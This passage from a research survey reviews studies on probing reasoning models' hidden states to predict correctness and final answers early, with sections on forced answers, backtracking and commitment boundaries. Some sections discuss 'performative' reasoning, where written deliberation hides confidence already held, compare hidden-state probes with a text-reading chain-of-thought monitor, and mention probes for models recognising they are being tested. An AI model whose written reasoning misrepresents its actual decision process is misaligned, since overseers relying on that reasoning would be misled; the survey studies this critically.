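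On a first set of puzzles, the probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its tokens. Difficulty explains much of that gap, since prompt length and the number of reasoning steps the proof needs reach 0.686 on their own. Kirin then generated 1,164 new puzzles from the two hardest levels. A baseline that combined token confidence with six features of the puzzle scored 0.681, the hidden states scored 0.683, and the two together scored 0.734. The interval for the gain over the baseline, from −0.006 to +0.109, just includes zero, and whether it does depends on how the software happens to divide the puzzles for training.

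The within-question result is clearer. Kirin took 73 pairs of attempts, each with one right and one wrong attempt at the same puzzle, and the probe scored the right one higher in 74% of them (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. When all 237 available pairs were scored, each with a probe that had not been trained on that puzzle, the figure was 71%.

Predicting from the text works about as well as predicting from the hidden states. A simple classifier that uses the words and letter sequences in the prompt and the same 48 tokens ranked 75% of the 73 pairs correctly, and a fine-tuned language model ranked 72% correctly. The hidden states may hold little information that a careful reader could not find in the opening.

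The signal is also closely related to when the model states its answer. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the wrong attempt stated its answer earlier than the right one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly but only 52% of the others. Kirin suggests that the model may be hurrying towards a wrong answer, which resembles the short failed attempts in two of Bulut's problems. In both studies, much of what distinguishes a bad attempt early on may be a sign that the model is about to answer too soon, and the probe may not be detecting errors in the reasoning at all.

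Kirin stopped generation at 448 tokens and excluded the roughly 30% of attempts that gave no usable answer. Those attempts were probably slow, and if many of them would have ended in wrong answers, the link between early answers and errors is weaker than it appears.

The result has also not carried over to other settings. On GSM8K, the school word problems, the probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly (interval 45% to 61%). On a related version of the model, it ranked 57% of 102 puzzle pairs correctly (interval 46% to 67%). Both intervals include chance (50%), but neither rules out a modest effect.

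Kirin uses "commits" for the point where the text first states an answer, which is different from the point after which reasoning no longer matters. The 74% shows that, on these puzzles, the opening contains information about success that the question does not. But a model that starts badly might still be able to recover, and comparing finished attempts cannot test whether it could.

### What the wording of a question gives away

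A probe can also use features of a question that have little to do with difficulty in the ordinary sense, such as dates. A language model will usually fail on questions about events after its knowledge cutoff, the point where its training data ends. If a benchmark mixes easy questions about the past with questions about recent events, a classifier can predict success from the year.

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) built ConfabQA, a set of 784 factual questions. It includes obscure questions about events before the cutoff, such as who won an acting award in 1968, so that an early date no longer implies an easy question. Kazei compared a probe on the hidden state at the end of the question with four classifiers without access to it. The first used the question's words, and the second used numerical features such as its length and the year it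 mentions. The third added the question's topic to those features, and the fourth added both its topic and its category (well known, obscure, or after the cutoff).

For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best of these classifiers at predicting correctness. It was 3.0 points better on questions from before the cutoff and 2.5 points worse on the obscure ones. All three differences are within the noise. But the probe beat the best classifier by 7.4 points at predicting whether the model would refuse to answer or answer wrongly. Kazei's explanation is that refusing is something the model itself does, so its hidden state must contain the decision at some point, while correctness depends on outside facts that the model may not represent.

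Llama 3.2 3B is an exception. On two other collections of trivia questions, its probe predicted correctness 21 to 25 points better than the question features did. When Kazei moved the probe from one dataset to another, it kept about four-fifths of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome. So a hidden state can contain much more information about future success than the question's wording does. But this is still information about the question, since the model had not yet written anything. Kazei's models also answered without a chain of thought.

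The Llama result shows why a text-only baseline is too weak for testing whether the first tokens add anything. The baseline needs to capture how hard the question is for the particular model, and the model's hidden state contains information about this that the text does not. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the pre-generation probe of Lugoloobi and colleagues scored 0.84, while a classifier using the words of the question scored only 0.64. If a probe applied after the first tokens also scored 0.84, comparing it with the text classifier would suggest that those tokens added 0.20 when they had added nothing.

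Human difficulty ratings don't solve this either. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B on competition problems rated for difficulty using students' results. At every reasoning setting, the probe predicted the model's success better than those ratings did. As the model reasoned more, the probe's estimates of difficulty for the model agreed less with the student ratings. The MATH difficulty levels in Bulut's baseline therefore leave out some of what makes a question hard for a model.

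The instructions around the question can also affect a probe. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Across 36 combinations of prompt wordings, with everything else held fixed, the apparent relationship between model size and this ability ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. Noël also found that a direction built to contain no information about testing recovered a substantial part of the published scores, because the two groups of prompts differed in surface form. Correctness probes have a different target, but David's used a single prompt template, so we can't tell how much the result depends on it.

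### Token limits and false errors

A token limit can make unfinished answers count as wrong, and Kirin measured how often this happened in an earlier experiment on GSM8K. With a limit of 224 new tokens, the original procedure labelled 60.6% of answers correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers the program could read were correct. The two percentages have different denominators, so the gap between them overstates the effect. A direct count found that the original procedure had labelled 747 of 2,400 answers wrong when they were right. A probe trained on those labels would mostly have learned to predict which solutions were long.

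On the first group of logic puzzles, Kirin found that probes on hidden states could predict which attempts would give no readable answer, with an AUROC of 0.713. This supports the suspicion that the experiments with 512-token limits, including David's, partly measured whether the model would finish. It also strengthens the difficulty explanation, because harder questions tend to need longer solutions. The limit turns some of these into failures, so the labels depend on the question more than the model's real accuracy does.

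How high the token limit must be depends on the task and the model. In a test described in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a limit of 256 tokens cut off 59.2% of answers, and accuracy did not come close to levelling off until the limit was 512. The paper recommends reporting the share of answers that reach the limit, because an accuracy score means little when that share is high.

Truncation can also bias a comparison between experimental conditions. *Retrieved but not ranked* (2026) describes a discarded pilot study in which the length limit cut off 49.6% of answers. Between 50% and 53% of answers were cut off when the prompt included extra context, compared with 38.6% when it did not. In one condition, the reported accuracy was 63.6%, but accuracy among completed answers was 82.9%.

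*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) proposes keeping unfinished attempts instead of dropping them, using a method from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event. When a patient leaves a medical trial early, the researcher knows only that the patient had survived until then. Similarly, an attempt that reaches the token limit shows only that the model needed more tokens, so the method records it as "censored" instead of wrong. It then estimates the probability that the model will have finished correctly, finished incorrectly, or not finished by any given limit.

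### Controls for a study of early prediction

To test whether the opening tokens carry information about an attempt beyond the question's difficulty, a researcher should sample many attempts at each question, at a stated temperature above zero, and report the AUROC within questions. Only questions with both right and wrong attempts contribute, so the benchmark should be neither too easy nor too hard for the model. Kirin's test on GSM8K had little power because the model was right about 95% of the time. The number of questions with mixed outcomes matters more than the number of attempts, because attempts at the same question are not independent evidence. Bulut's 22 problems and the 43 puzzles behind Kirin's main result are both small samples.

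The training and test sets should not share questions. Otherwise the probe can learn which questions the model tends to get right and appear to predict the outcomes of new attempts at them. Kirin reports that having related items in both sets inflated the results of an earlier paper.

With only one attempt per question, a researcher can measure only how much the opening improves on a prediction from the question. That baseline prediction should use the hidden state at the question's last token as well as the text, topic, length and any difficulty ratings. When Kirin added that hidden state to the baseline on the harder puzzles, the first 48 tokens still improved the AUROC by 0.049 (interval 0.008 to 0.089), although this result also depended on how the data were split.

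Combining the baseline with the probe poorly can also undermine the comparison. Kirin originally compressed thousands of hidden-state values together with a few question features. The question features got almost no weight, so the combined probe behaved as if they were absent. Kirin now compresses only the hidden states and adds the question features afterwards.

A separate classifier should read the same opening text, to show whether the probe finds anything that is not already visible there. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) set a useful standard for this comparison in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. Before evaluating their probes, they decided that a probe would have to beat the best method without hidden states by at least 0.05 AUROC. On completed chains of thought from two Qwen3 models, their probe scored 0.81. A classifier using eleven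 features of the text, such as how often the model backtracks and where its answer appears, scored 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The probe was reliably better, but by less than the required 0.05.

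## Probes that read which answer the model will give

Predicting the model's answer avoids the main weakness of correctness probes, because knowing that a question is easy does not help predict whether the model will choose B or C. However, the answer can often still be predicted from the question alone. Models answer most questions on common benchmarks correctly, so any predictor that can solve the question can usually predict the model's choice.

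Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, tested Qwen3-32B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The model scored 91.4% with a chain of thought and 78.8% without one, so it must have given the same correct answer both ways on at least 70% of the questions. A probe that could read only the answer the model would give without a chain of thought would therefore predict most of its final answers.

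### Comparing the hidden states with the text

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared how early a model's answer can be read from its hidden states and from its written reasoning. They studied two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion), at temperatures above zero. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a version of MMLU with its faulty questions marked, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Each question had four options, and the target was the option the model finally chose, right or wrong.

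They predicted that choice from each point in the chain of thought in three ways:

- A probe used the hidden states up to that point.
- For a forced answer, they ended the reasoning there and took the model's probabilities for the four letters.
- A monitor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the question and the reasoning so far. It named the option the model seemed to favour, or returned "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign. Its instructions told it not to solve the question itself.

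The probe was an attention probe, which combines the hidden states of all the tokens so far. In a simple version, the probe learns a vector q and gives token i, with hidden state hᵢ, the weight

aᵢ = exp(q·hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·hⱼ).

The probe then applies a linear classifier to the weighted average of the hidden states, Σ aᵢhᵢ. Tokens whose hidden states align with q get most of the weight, so the probe can pick out a few informative tokens among thousands. Boppana and colleagues trained the probe on chains cut at random points so that it would work at any point in a chain.

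An ordinary linear probe, which uses the hidden state of a single token, averaged 31.9% accuracy over all positions in R1's MMLU chains, barely above chance (28%). The attention probe averaged 88.0%. Boppana and colleagues suggest that the model updates its answer at particular tokens and does not store it in every hidden state.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) gives this explanation some support. Mehrafarin and Konstas copied single hidden states from a chain of thought into a run of the same model that had to answer at once. Averaged over 25 tasks, only 17% of the states from Llama-3.1-8B and 28% of those from Qwen2.5-7B led to the correct answer. But a linear probe on a single state could predict fairly well which states would work, with a mean AUROC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. So linear probes can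 extract useful information from single states in the middle of a chain, even if most of those states do not contain a usable answer. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used linear probes to read yes-or-no answers at a fixed position, the last token before the reasoning starts, as a first step towards steering those answers.

A more powerful probe may solve the questions itself rather than read the model's answer. To rule this out, Boppana and colleagues trained an identical probe on random labels and found that it scored at chance. This check shows little, because no probe could learn to predict real answers from random labels. Han and colleagues provide better evidence. They trained the same kind of probe on Qwen3-8B and tested it on 102 questions that the model got wrong. The probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct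 answer only 11.5% of the time.

### The head start on easy questions

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final choice well from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor reached similar accuracy later. The best probes were well above chance while the model was still processing the question. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

Boppana and colleagues summarise this by comparing how steeply the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rises along the chain. For example, if the probe rises from 80% to 95% and the monitor from 40% to 95%, their slopes over the whole chain are 0.15 and 0.55, a difference of 0.40. When both methods end at about the same accuracy, the difference in slope is roughly the probe's initial lead in accuracy over the monitor.

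| Model and questions | Slope difference, probe and monitor | Slope difference, forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The head start almost vanishes on the harder questions for R1, but falls by only about half for GPT-OSS. The probes used on GPQA-Diamond were also at a disadvantage, because Boppana and colleagues had trained them only on MMLU. Averaged over the chain, they predicted 68% of R1's answers and 51% of GPT-OSS's. A probe trained on GPQA-Diamond might have predicted the answer earlier. But forced answers need no training and show the same pattern, so poor transfer is unlikely to explain all of the difference between easy and hard questions.

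### What "performative" reasoning means

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model is already strongly confident of its answer but keeps writing what looks like deliberation, without revealing that confidence. In one example, R1 is asked what the term "New World Order" meant. Immediately after the prompt, the probe gives option B a probability above 90%. R1 then writes that it needs to recall the term and goes through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction stays the same.

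Their contrasting example is a question about the output of a line of Python 3. The probe's top answer is at first the one that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence reaches 90% after R1 has considered each option. At the 38th step, R1's reasoning brings up the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switch to another answer. The probe was about as confident in the first example, so its confidence there does not show that later reasoning could not have changed the answer.

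The slope differences show that the hidden states contain information about the eventual choice that this monitor does not get from the text. Part of the difference comes from the monitor's instructions. A capable model that was free to solve the questions could predict most of R1's MMLU answers before R1 had written anything, so a monitor with that freedom would have started much closer to the probe. Boppana and colleagues do not report such a baseline, which would correspond to the question-only baselines that correctness probes need. Without it, we can't tell how much of the early signal is specific to the model being probed.

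We also cannot tell how much of the signal is specific to the attempt rather than to the question, because the test set has about one chain per question. Xu et al. and Han et al. also do not test whether their answer probes can distinguish between attempts at the same question.

Even when a probe can predict the final answer very early, the reasoning that follows may still matter. If a model rechecks its answer and finds no mistake, it will keep that answer and the probe's prediction will stay the same throughout, even if finding a mistake would have changed the answer. Boppana and colleagues did not alter the text or the hidden states to test this.

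The paper attributes "performative" reasoning to how models like R1 are trained. Training mainly rewards correct final answers, so it puts little pressure on the models to keep their reasoning short or to state an answer as soon as they have one. The word "performative" therefore need not mean that the model is putting on a show.

### Backtracking and changes of mind

Words like "wait" and "actually" are informative only if a model writes them more or less often when its answer is settled. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark the steps, roughly paragraphs, where R1 reconsidered, corrected itself or reported a sudden realisation. In 215 of R1's 522 MMLU chains, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. Those chains contained 0.020 such moments per step, compared with 0.045 in the other chains. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096.

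According to the abstract, these moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction. These figures don't support so strong a claim, since even the chains with steady high confidence contain about one such moment for every fifty steps, nearly half the rate in the others. Question difficulty could also produce the correlation, because harder questions probably lower the probe's confidence and give the model more to reconsider, even if no individual "wait" marks a change in its answer.

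The evidence from timing is inconclusive. On MMLU, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider within ten steps of a large shift in the probe's prediction as at other times, but this pattern did not hold on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS, the written reconsideration tended to come before the shift, and the results changed substantially with the length of the window and the size of shift that counted as large. At most, frequent backtracking is a sign that the model is uncertain about the question as a whole.

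### How far ahead the answer is readable

Xu and colleagues chose tasks on which a model could hardly know the answer in advance. Their method, Tele-Lens, takes a single hidden state h from any point in the reasoning and computes

P = softmax(GeLU(hA)B · L).

The matrix A compresses the hidden state to 256 numbers, GeLU is a smooth nonlinear function, and B expands the result back to the hidden state's original size. L is the model's output layer, which normally converts the last hidden state into scores for the next token. Xu and colleagues trained A and B and left L unchanged. They trained separate versions to predict the final answer and the next eight tokens, and a variant without L to predict the total length of the reasoning.

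They applied it to twelve tasks. Three require an explicit procedure, such as deciding whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence (Parity) or whether two points lie on the same loop of arrows (Cycle). Five involve mathematics or logic puzzles, and four mainly test knowledge or reading. They turned the mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions so that every task had a fixed set of answers. They studied Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on these tasks with reinforcement learning. The smaller model's chains were about an eighth as long as Qwen3-32B's.

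On the three procedural tasks, Tele-Lens stayed near chance from the start of the reasoning until almost the end. In Parity, the models count through the sequence one digit at a time. The table gives the probability that Tele-Lens assigned to the final answer at the last few digits. Chance is 0.5.

| Point in the reasoning | 7B model trained on the tasks | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| After the third-last digit | 0.51 | 0.52 |
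| After the second-last digit | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| After the last digit | 0.97 | 0.94 |

Tele-Lens can't read the answer after the second-last digit, even though the model has only one more digit to check and that digit is in the prompt. In Cycle, the answer likewise becomes readable only once the model has written out a complete path or loop. Xu and colleagues call this a "myopic" horizon, meaning that the hidden states mostly support the next step and do not contain a plan for the whole solution.

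On MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, the answer was partly readable from the first tokens, as in Boppana and colleagues' results. Xu and colleagues regard this early signal as a rough impression of the answer, because answers read from it were correct less often than the model's own answers without reasoning. But the hidden state might contain a better answer than Tele-Lens can extract, because when the model answers directly, its remaining layers can do far more computation on that state than a small adapter can.

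The other two targets also show little sign of long-range planning. When Tele-Lens predicted upcoming tokens, the correct token was among its top five guesses more than half the time for the next two tokens, but accuracy declined further ahead. It did well over a longer stretch only on tasks with very regular solutions, such as Parity and Cycle.

Predictions of reasoning length from the first tokens were unreliable on most tasks. They were accurate on Parity, but there the length of the reasoning depends on the length of the sequence in the prompt. On Cycle, it depends on the path between two points, and the prediction failed. David's probe may have partly predicted which chains would reach the 512-token limit. To do that, it would need some cue to length, and these results suggest that the cue would come from the question rather than from a plan for the solution. David's mixture of very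 easy and very hard problems would provide such a cue.

### The next answer the model will mention

Han and colleagues warn that in the middle of a chain, an answer probe may detect the next candidate the model will mention rather than its final answer. Suppose a model is working out which of five people owns a key. If the probe outputs "Anna" just before the model writes "Anna cannot be the owner", and the model later gives Anna as its answer, an experimenter could mistake a signal of the upcoming mention for evidence that the model had already decided.

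To separate the two possibilities, they train two versions of a probe at the same positions, one to predict the candidate the model will mention next (M) and one to predict its final answer (F). They choose positions just before the model first mentions a wrong candidate, and only in chains where it has not yet named the right one. M and F therefore always differ, so a probe that has picked up only the next mention will fail to predict F.

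The two targets have different chance levels. With K candidates, a guess at F is right with probability 1/K. M is always a wrong candidate, so a probe that had merely learned to exclude the right one would score 1/(K − 1). The emission gap compares how far each probe exceeds its own chance level, averaged over questions:

gap = [accuracy on M − average of 1/(K − 1)] − [accuracy on F − average of 1/K].

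The main experiments used DecisionDepth, a set of artificial puzzles in which the model follows rules or code names to one of several candidates. Every candidate appears once, in the same role and at a random place, so surface features don't reveal the answer. With thinking mode off, the models wrote their reasoning as ordinary text, and the analysis included only correct attempts. The table also includes logical-deduction puzzles from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard.

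| Model and task | Next mention (chance) | Final answer (chance) | Emission gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) | 0.696 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) | 0.575 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logical deduction | 0.705 (0.211) | 0.166 (0.173) | 0.511 |

Probes can almost always identify a wrong candidate answer from Qwen3.5-4B's hidden state just before the model states it, but they can recover very little about the final answer from that state. The result on logical deduction is weaker evidence because only 61 puzzles had a suitable position. Han and colleagues therefore used a larger set that includes positions after the model has already named the right answer.

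In DecisionDepth, the probe can read the final answer only shortly before the model writes it. Sixteen tokens before the conclusion first names the answer, the probe's accuracy is 0.182, about chance. It rises to 0.393 at four tokens before and 0.857 at one token before, then drops to 0.389 two tokens after. This rise and fall looks more like preparation to write a particular word than a stable decision, which should not become harder to read right after the model states it.

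A low score for F could also mean that the probe is too weak to find the answer. Han and colleagues tested this by adding an artificial signal for the right answer to Qwen3.5-4B's hidden states. The probe's accuracy rose from 0.221 without the signal to 0.975 with the signal at full strength. It was 0.317 at a tenth of that strength and 0.249 at a thirtieth. So the probe can detect a fairly weak signal of this form, but the model could still represent its answer in a form the probe would miss.

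### When the final answer is easier to read

In a counterexample from the same paper, Han and colleagues trained attention probes on Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode on, and tested them on 467 MMLU questions. They used every point in the reasoning where the model was about to mention an option other than its final answer. Accuracy exceeded that of always guessing the most common letter by 0.628 for the model's final answer, but by only 0.230 for the option it was about to mention.

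The final answer had an advantage in this comparison because it stays the same throughout a chain, while the next mention keeps changing. The two margins therefore don't measure how much information the hidden states contain about each target. But the hidden states do contain an early signal of the final answer. Before the model had mentioned any option letter, the probe for the final answer still beat always guessing the most common letter by 0.402. A probe that only detected the option the model was about to write could not have done this, because that option was always different from the final answer.

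The imminent-mention problem therefore does not account for Boppana and colleagues' results on MMLU. A high score from an answer probe still needs this control wherever the reasoning names several candidate answers.

An earlier attempt to reproduce the early signal failed. Han and colleagues tested R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the distilled model from Bulut's reconstruction, on MMLU-Redux. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, their probe predicted the model's final answer letter with an accuracy of 0.294, compared with 0.267 for always guessing the most common letter. By the end of the reasoning, the probe's accuracy had risen to 0.915.

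This partly fits what Boppana and colleagues found when they compared R1 with its distilled versions. The attention probe's accuracy on MMLU, averaged over the whole chain, rose with model size:

| Model | Average probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill, 1.5B | 55.4% |
| R1-Distill, 7B | 64.5% |
| R1-Distill, 14B | 71.8% |
| R1-Distill, 32B | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671B | 88.0% |

In the full R1, probe accuracy was high almost immediately. In the 7B to 32B models, it stayed level for much of the chain and rose late, and in the 1.5B model it started near chance. Boppana and colleagues suggest that larger models store more of the relevant knowledge and so depend less on reasoning. Some of the trend may come from the probes themselves, because training them was unstable for the 14B and 32B models, and in the 14B model they failed at most layers.

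Model size probably doesn't fully explain Han and colleagues' null result. Boppana and colleagues tested the same 7B model, and an average of 64.5% would be hard to reach if its answer were almost unreadable a quarter of the way through. Their probes could use all the tokens so far, while Han and colleagues' could use only a window of 64, which would have missed any informative tokens that came earlier. Han and colleagues also left out 330 of their 1,000 questions because the model gave no answer within 4,096 tokens.

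### Recall, model size, probes and positions

Whether a probe can read the answer early seems to depend mainly on whether the model could have given that answer without reasoning. The accuracies below come from Xu and colleagues for Qwen3-32B and from Han and colleagues for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Task and model | Chance | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Final answer readable early? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
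| Parity, Qwen3-32B | 50% | 46.8% | 80.9% | No |
| Cycle, Qwen3-32B | 50% | 45.4% | 96.6% | No |
| DecisionDepth, Llama-3.1-8B | 18% | 17.8% | 51.1% | Barely, if at all |
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen3-32B | 20% | 77.6% | 82.3% | Partly |
| MMLU, Qwen3-32B | 25% | 78.8% | 91.4% | Partly |

On the first three tasks, the models do no better than guessing unless they reason, so there is no correct answer for a probe to find at the start. On the last two, a model can often recall the answer while processing the question. An early probe may be reading the answer the model would give without reasoning, which is often but not always its final answer. Qwen3-32B's gain from reasoning on MMLU means its answers with and without reasoning differ on at least one question in eight. A probe that read only the immediate answer would mispredict the final answer on those questions.

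This would also explain the effect of model size, because a larger model can answer more questions by recall. A 1.5B model may need several written steps to answer an MMLU question that a 671B model can answer without any. Difficulty in this sense depends on both the question and the model, as it did for the correctness probes.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, trained attention probes to detect whether, at each sentence, the model has no firm answer, a temporary one or its final one. They got the training labels by forcing the model to answer partway through its reasoning. In their data, when the answer settles depends more on the model family than on the difficulty of the task. Gemma 4 typically settles on its final answer after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS after 43% to 68%.

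But Scalena and colleagues kept only chains where the model would have been wrong without reasoning and where reasoning made it much more confident of the correct answer. This excludes questions a model can answer by recall, which produce the strongest early signals in Boppana and colleagues' study. Among the remaining questions, differences in how long each model family keeps writing after reaching an answer could easily outweigh differences in difficulty.

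The type of probe matters most when a study fails to read the answer. With only a linear probe on single tokens, Boppana and colleagues would have concluded that R1's answer was unreadable for most of the chain. Han and colleagues also tried a small probe on the last token of MMLU prompts and got 0.266, where chance is 0.250, although the same probe could detect an artificial signal planted there. Tele-Lens could partly read the answer to MMLU questions from single hidden states near the start of the reasoning, but it was a nonlinear probe with far more training data. Failing to read the answer early is convincing only when there is independent evidence that the model could not have known it, as with Parity.

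The next mention is easier to read on DecisionDepth and the final answer is easier to read on MMLU, but the reason is less clear. A difference between models is unlikely to be the full explanation. When Han and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-4B on MMLU in an exploratory test, the final answer was also easier to read, by 0.356, at one of the two layers they examined. The task, probe, positions and thinking mode had all changed together, so they tried to separate these factors by running the MMLU procedure on DecisionDepth. The probes for the next mention did not train reliably in either model, so that comparison produced no usable result.

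## Cutting the reasoning short and forcing an answer

Researchers have to train a probe before it can read an answer from a model's hidden states, and a weak probe can miss an answer that is there. Cutting the reasoning short and forcing an answer avoids both problems, because the model produces the answer itself. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the method in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* to track a model's answer from sentence to sentence.

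### How the method works

The procedure has six steps:

1. Let the model write a complete chain of thought and a final answer, then split the chain into its n sentences.
2. Keep the question and the first i sentences, and delete the rest.
3. Add the marker that ends the model's reasoning, so that it moves on to its answer.
4. Add an answer cue, which is the beginning of an answer for the model to complete. For multiple-choice questions, the cue is the start of a data field named "answer", so the next token should be an option letter.
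5. Record the answer, Aᵢ.
6. Repeat for every i from 0 to n.

Forcing an answer at successive points in the reasoning gives a series of answers A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, where A₀ is the model's answer without any reasoning. If every forced answer, including A₀, matches the final answer, the answer was stable before the model wrote its first token.

A forced answer shows what the model answers when its remaining reasoning is cut off. If this matches the final answer, the model could have reached that answer without the rest of the chain. A match doesn't show that the model was committed to the answer, though. In the 47 + 38 example, a model might give 85 at every cut and still answer 75 if someone changed the carry in its reasoning.

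### How often the forced answer changes

Datta and colleagues count an answer switch wherever Aᵢ differs from Aᵢ₊₁. The last switch is at

t* = max{i : Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁},

with t* = −1 if the answer never changes. A transient flip is a change that lasts at most three steps before the model returns to its earlier answer. To remove such flips, they smooth the series by accepting a new answer only after it has appeared several times in a row. Suppose the forced answers are C, C, B, C, C, D, D, D, D. The raw series has three switches, and the brief move to B is a transient flip. If a new answer must appear three times in a row, only the switch from C to D remains.

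They applied this to four tasks: multiple-choice questions with four options; mathematics problems with numeric answers; search, where the model writes a query; and tool selection, where it picks one tool from a list. Two search queries count as the same answer if their meanings are close enough by an automatic measure. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model.

| Task | Answer never changes, raw | Answer never changes, smoothed | Average switches, raw | Average switches, smoothed | Tokens after last switch, smoothed |
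|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 58.6% | 67.0% | 3.59 | 0.61 | 867 |
| Numeric answer | 19.4% | 23.5% | 7.15 | 1.64 | 1,193 |
| Search query | 53.5% | 63.0% | 0.85 | 0.41 | 107 |
| Tool selection | 97.7% | 98.8% | 0.21 | 0.02 | 856 |

Datta and colleagues conclude that Qwen3-4B changes its answer on only 32% of questions and writes about 760 tokens after the last switch. Both figures appear to come from the smoothed series. In the raw series, the model changes its answer on about 37% of questions and, averaged over the four tasks, writes about 550 tokens after the last switch.

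The figure of 760 tokens is also less reliable than it looks, because the average seems to cover only chains in which the answer changed. If it included chains with no switch, all of their tokens would count as coming after the last switch, and the share for tool selection would be almost 100% instead of the reported 57%. The answer changed in only about twelve of the 1,000 tool-selection chains, so one of the four task averages seems to be based on those twelve.

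The 32% depends heavily on the mix of tasks. The smoothed answer changes on about 43% of questions when tool selection is excluded, and on more than three-quarters of the numeric problems. Answering the test questions immediately would also have lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy far more on the numeric problems (by 60.3 percentage points) than on multiple choice (by 14.6 points).

Part of the difference between tasks may come from the method. Halfway through a calculation, the text contains partial results, any of which could serve as a numeric answer. A forced answer may repeat the latest one, and this then counts as a switch. With multiple choice, the model must pick one of the options, so most partial results cannot appear as answers.

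The way Datta and colleagues record numeric answers could also hide changes of answer. They kept only problems whose correct answer is a single token, and at each cut they recorded only the most probable next token. In an example from Scalena and colleagues, Qwen3-14B writes 49 as two tokens, 4 and 9. If Qwen3-4B does the same, a forced answer of 42 would be recorded as 4, the same as a final answer of 4.

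An answer can be stable without being well founded. Datta and colleagues also used Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-level questions. Only 5.2% of the answers were right, but the smoothed answer never changed on 49% of the questions. Many of these unchanged answers were probably early guesses that the reasoning never displaced. The smoothed answer never changed on 44% of the questions in GPQA-Diamond, the graduate-level science set, and on 27% of those from AIME 2026, a school mathematics competition. The AIME percentages are consistent with a sample of only eleven problems.

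### The largest jump in confidence

Scalena and colleagues track the model's confidence as well as its answer. At each cut, they look at the probabilities the model gives to the possible first tokens of its answer and take the highest. They call this the step confidence, pᵢ. The commitment boundary is the sentence that raises it most:

i* = argmax (pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁).

"Commitment" here means that confidence in the forced answer becomes high and stays high. For example, if confidence is 0.20 without reasoning and 0.25, 0.24, 0.91 and 0.93 after each of four successive sentences, the boundary is the third sentence.

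Every chain has a largest jump in confidence, even if confidence rises steadily, so the boundary's definition alone does not show that the answer has settled. But in 3,119 chains that GPT-OSS-20B wrote for MATH problems, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. In all the data, confidence after the boundary also stayed above the midpoint between its level without reasoning and its level at the end. The earlier figures for when an answer settles (13% to 23% of the way through the reasoning for Gemma 4 and 43% to 68% for GPT-OSS-20B) are the positions of this boundary.

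Scalena and colleagues tested whether the text after the boundary still matters by corrupting numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's chains on AIME 2025. They changed a random share of the numbers by 1 to 5, then forced an answer. In one condition, they kept the whole chain and corrupted only numbers after the boundary. In the other, they deleted everything after the boundary and corrupted numbers in the remaining text.

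| Share of numbers corrupted | Answer unchanged, corruption before the boundary | Answer unchanged, corruption after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The difference is large, but the two conditions differ in more than the location of the corruption. When the early numbers are wrong, the model has no later text to correct them, but when the late numbers are wrong, it still has the intact working that led to its answer. A fairer test would corrupt the early numbers and keep the later text. Corrupting half of the numbers in the later text also changed 28% of the answers (second column), so Scalena and colleagues' conclusion that these steps have "little to no influence" on the output is too strong.

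Before the boundary, forcing an answer sometimes produces a confident one that differs from the final answer, called a mid-guess. Different attempts at the same question often contain the same mid-guesses. In GPT-OSS-20B's chains on MATH, the median overlap between two attempts was 0.71, measured as the number of mid-guesses they share divided by the number of distinct mid-guesses across the two. Some mid-guesses may be partial results that most solutions pass through. The overlap suggests that the question shapes much of the reasoning as well as the answer.

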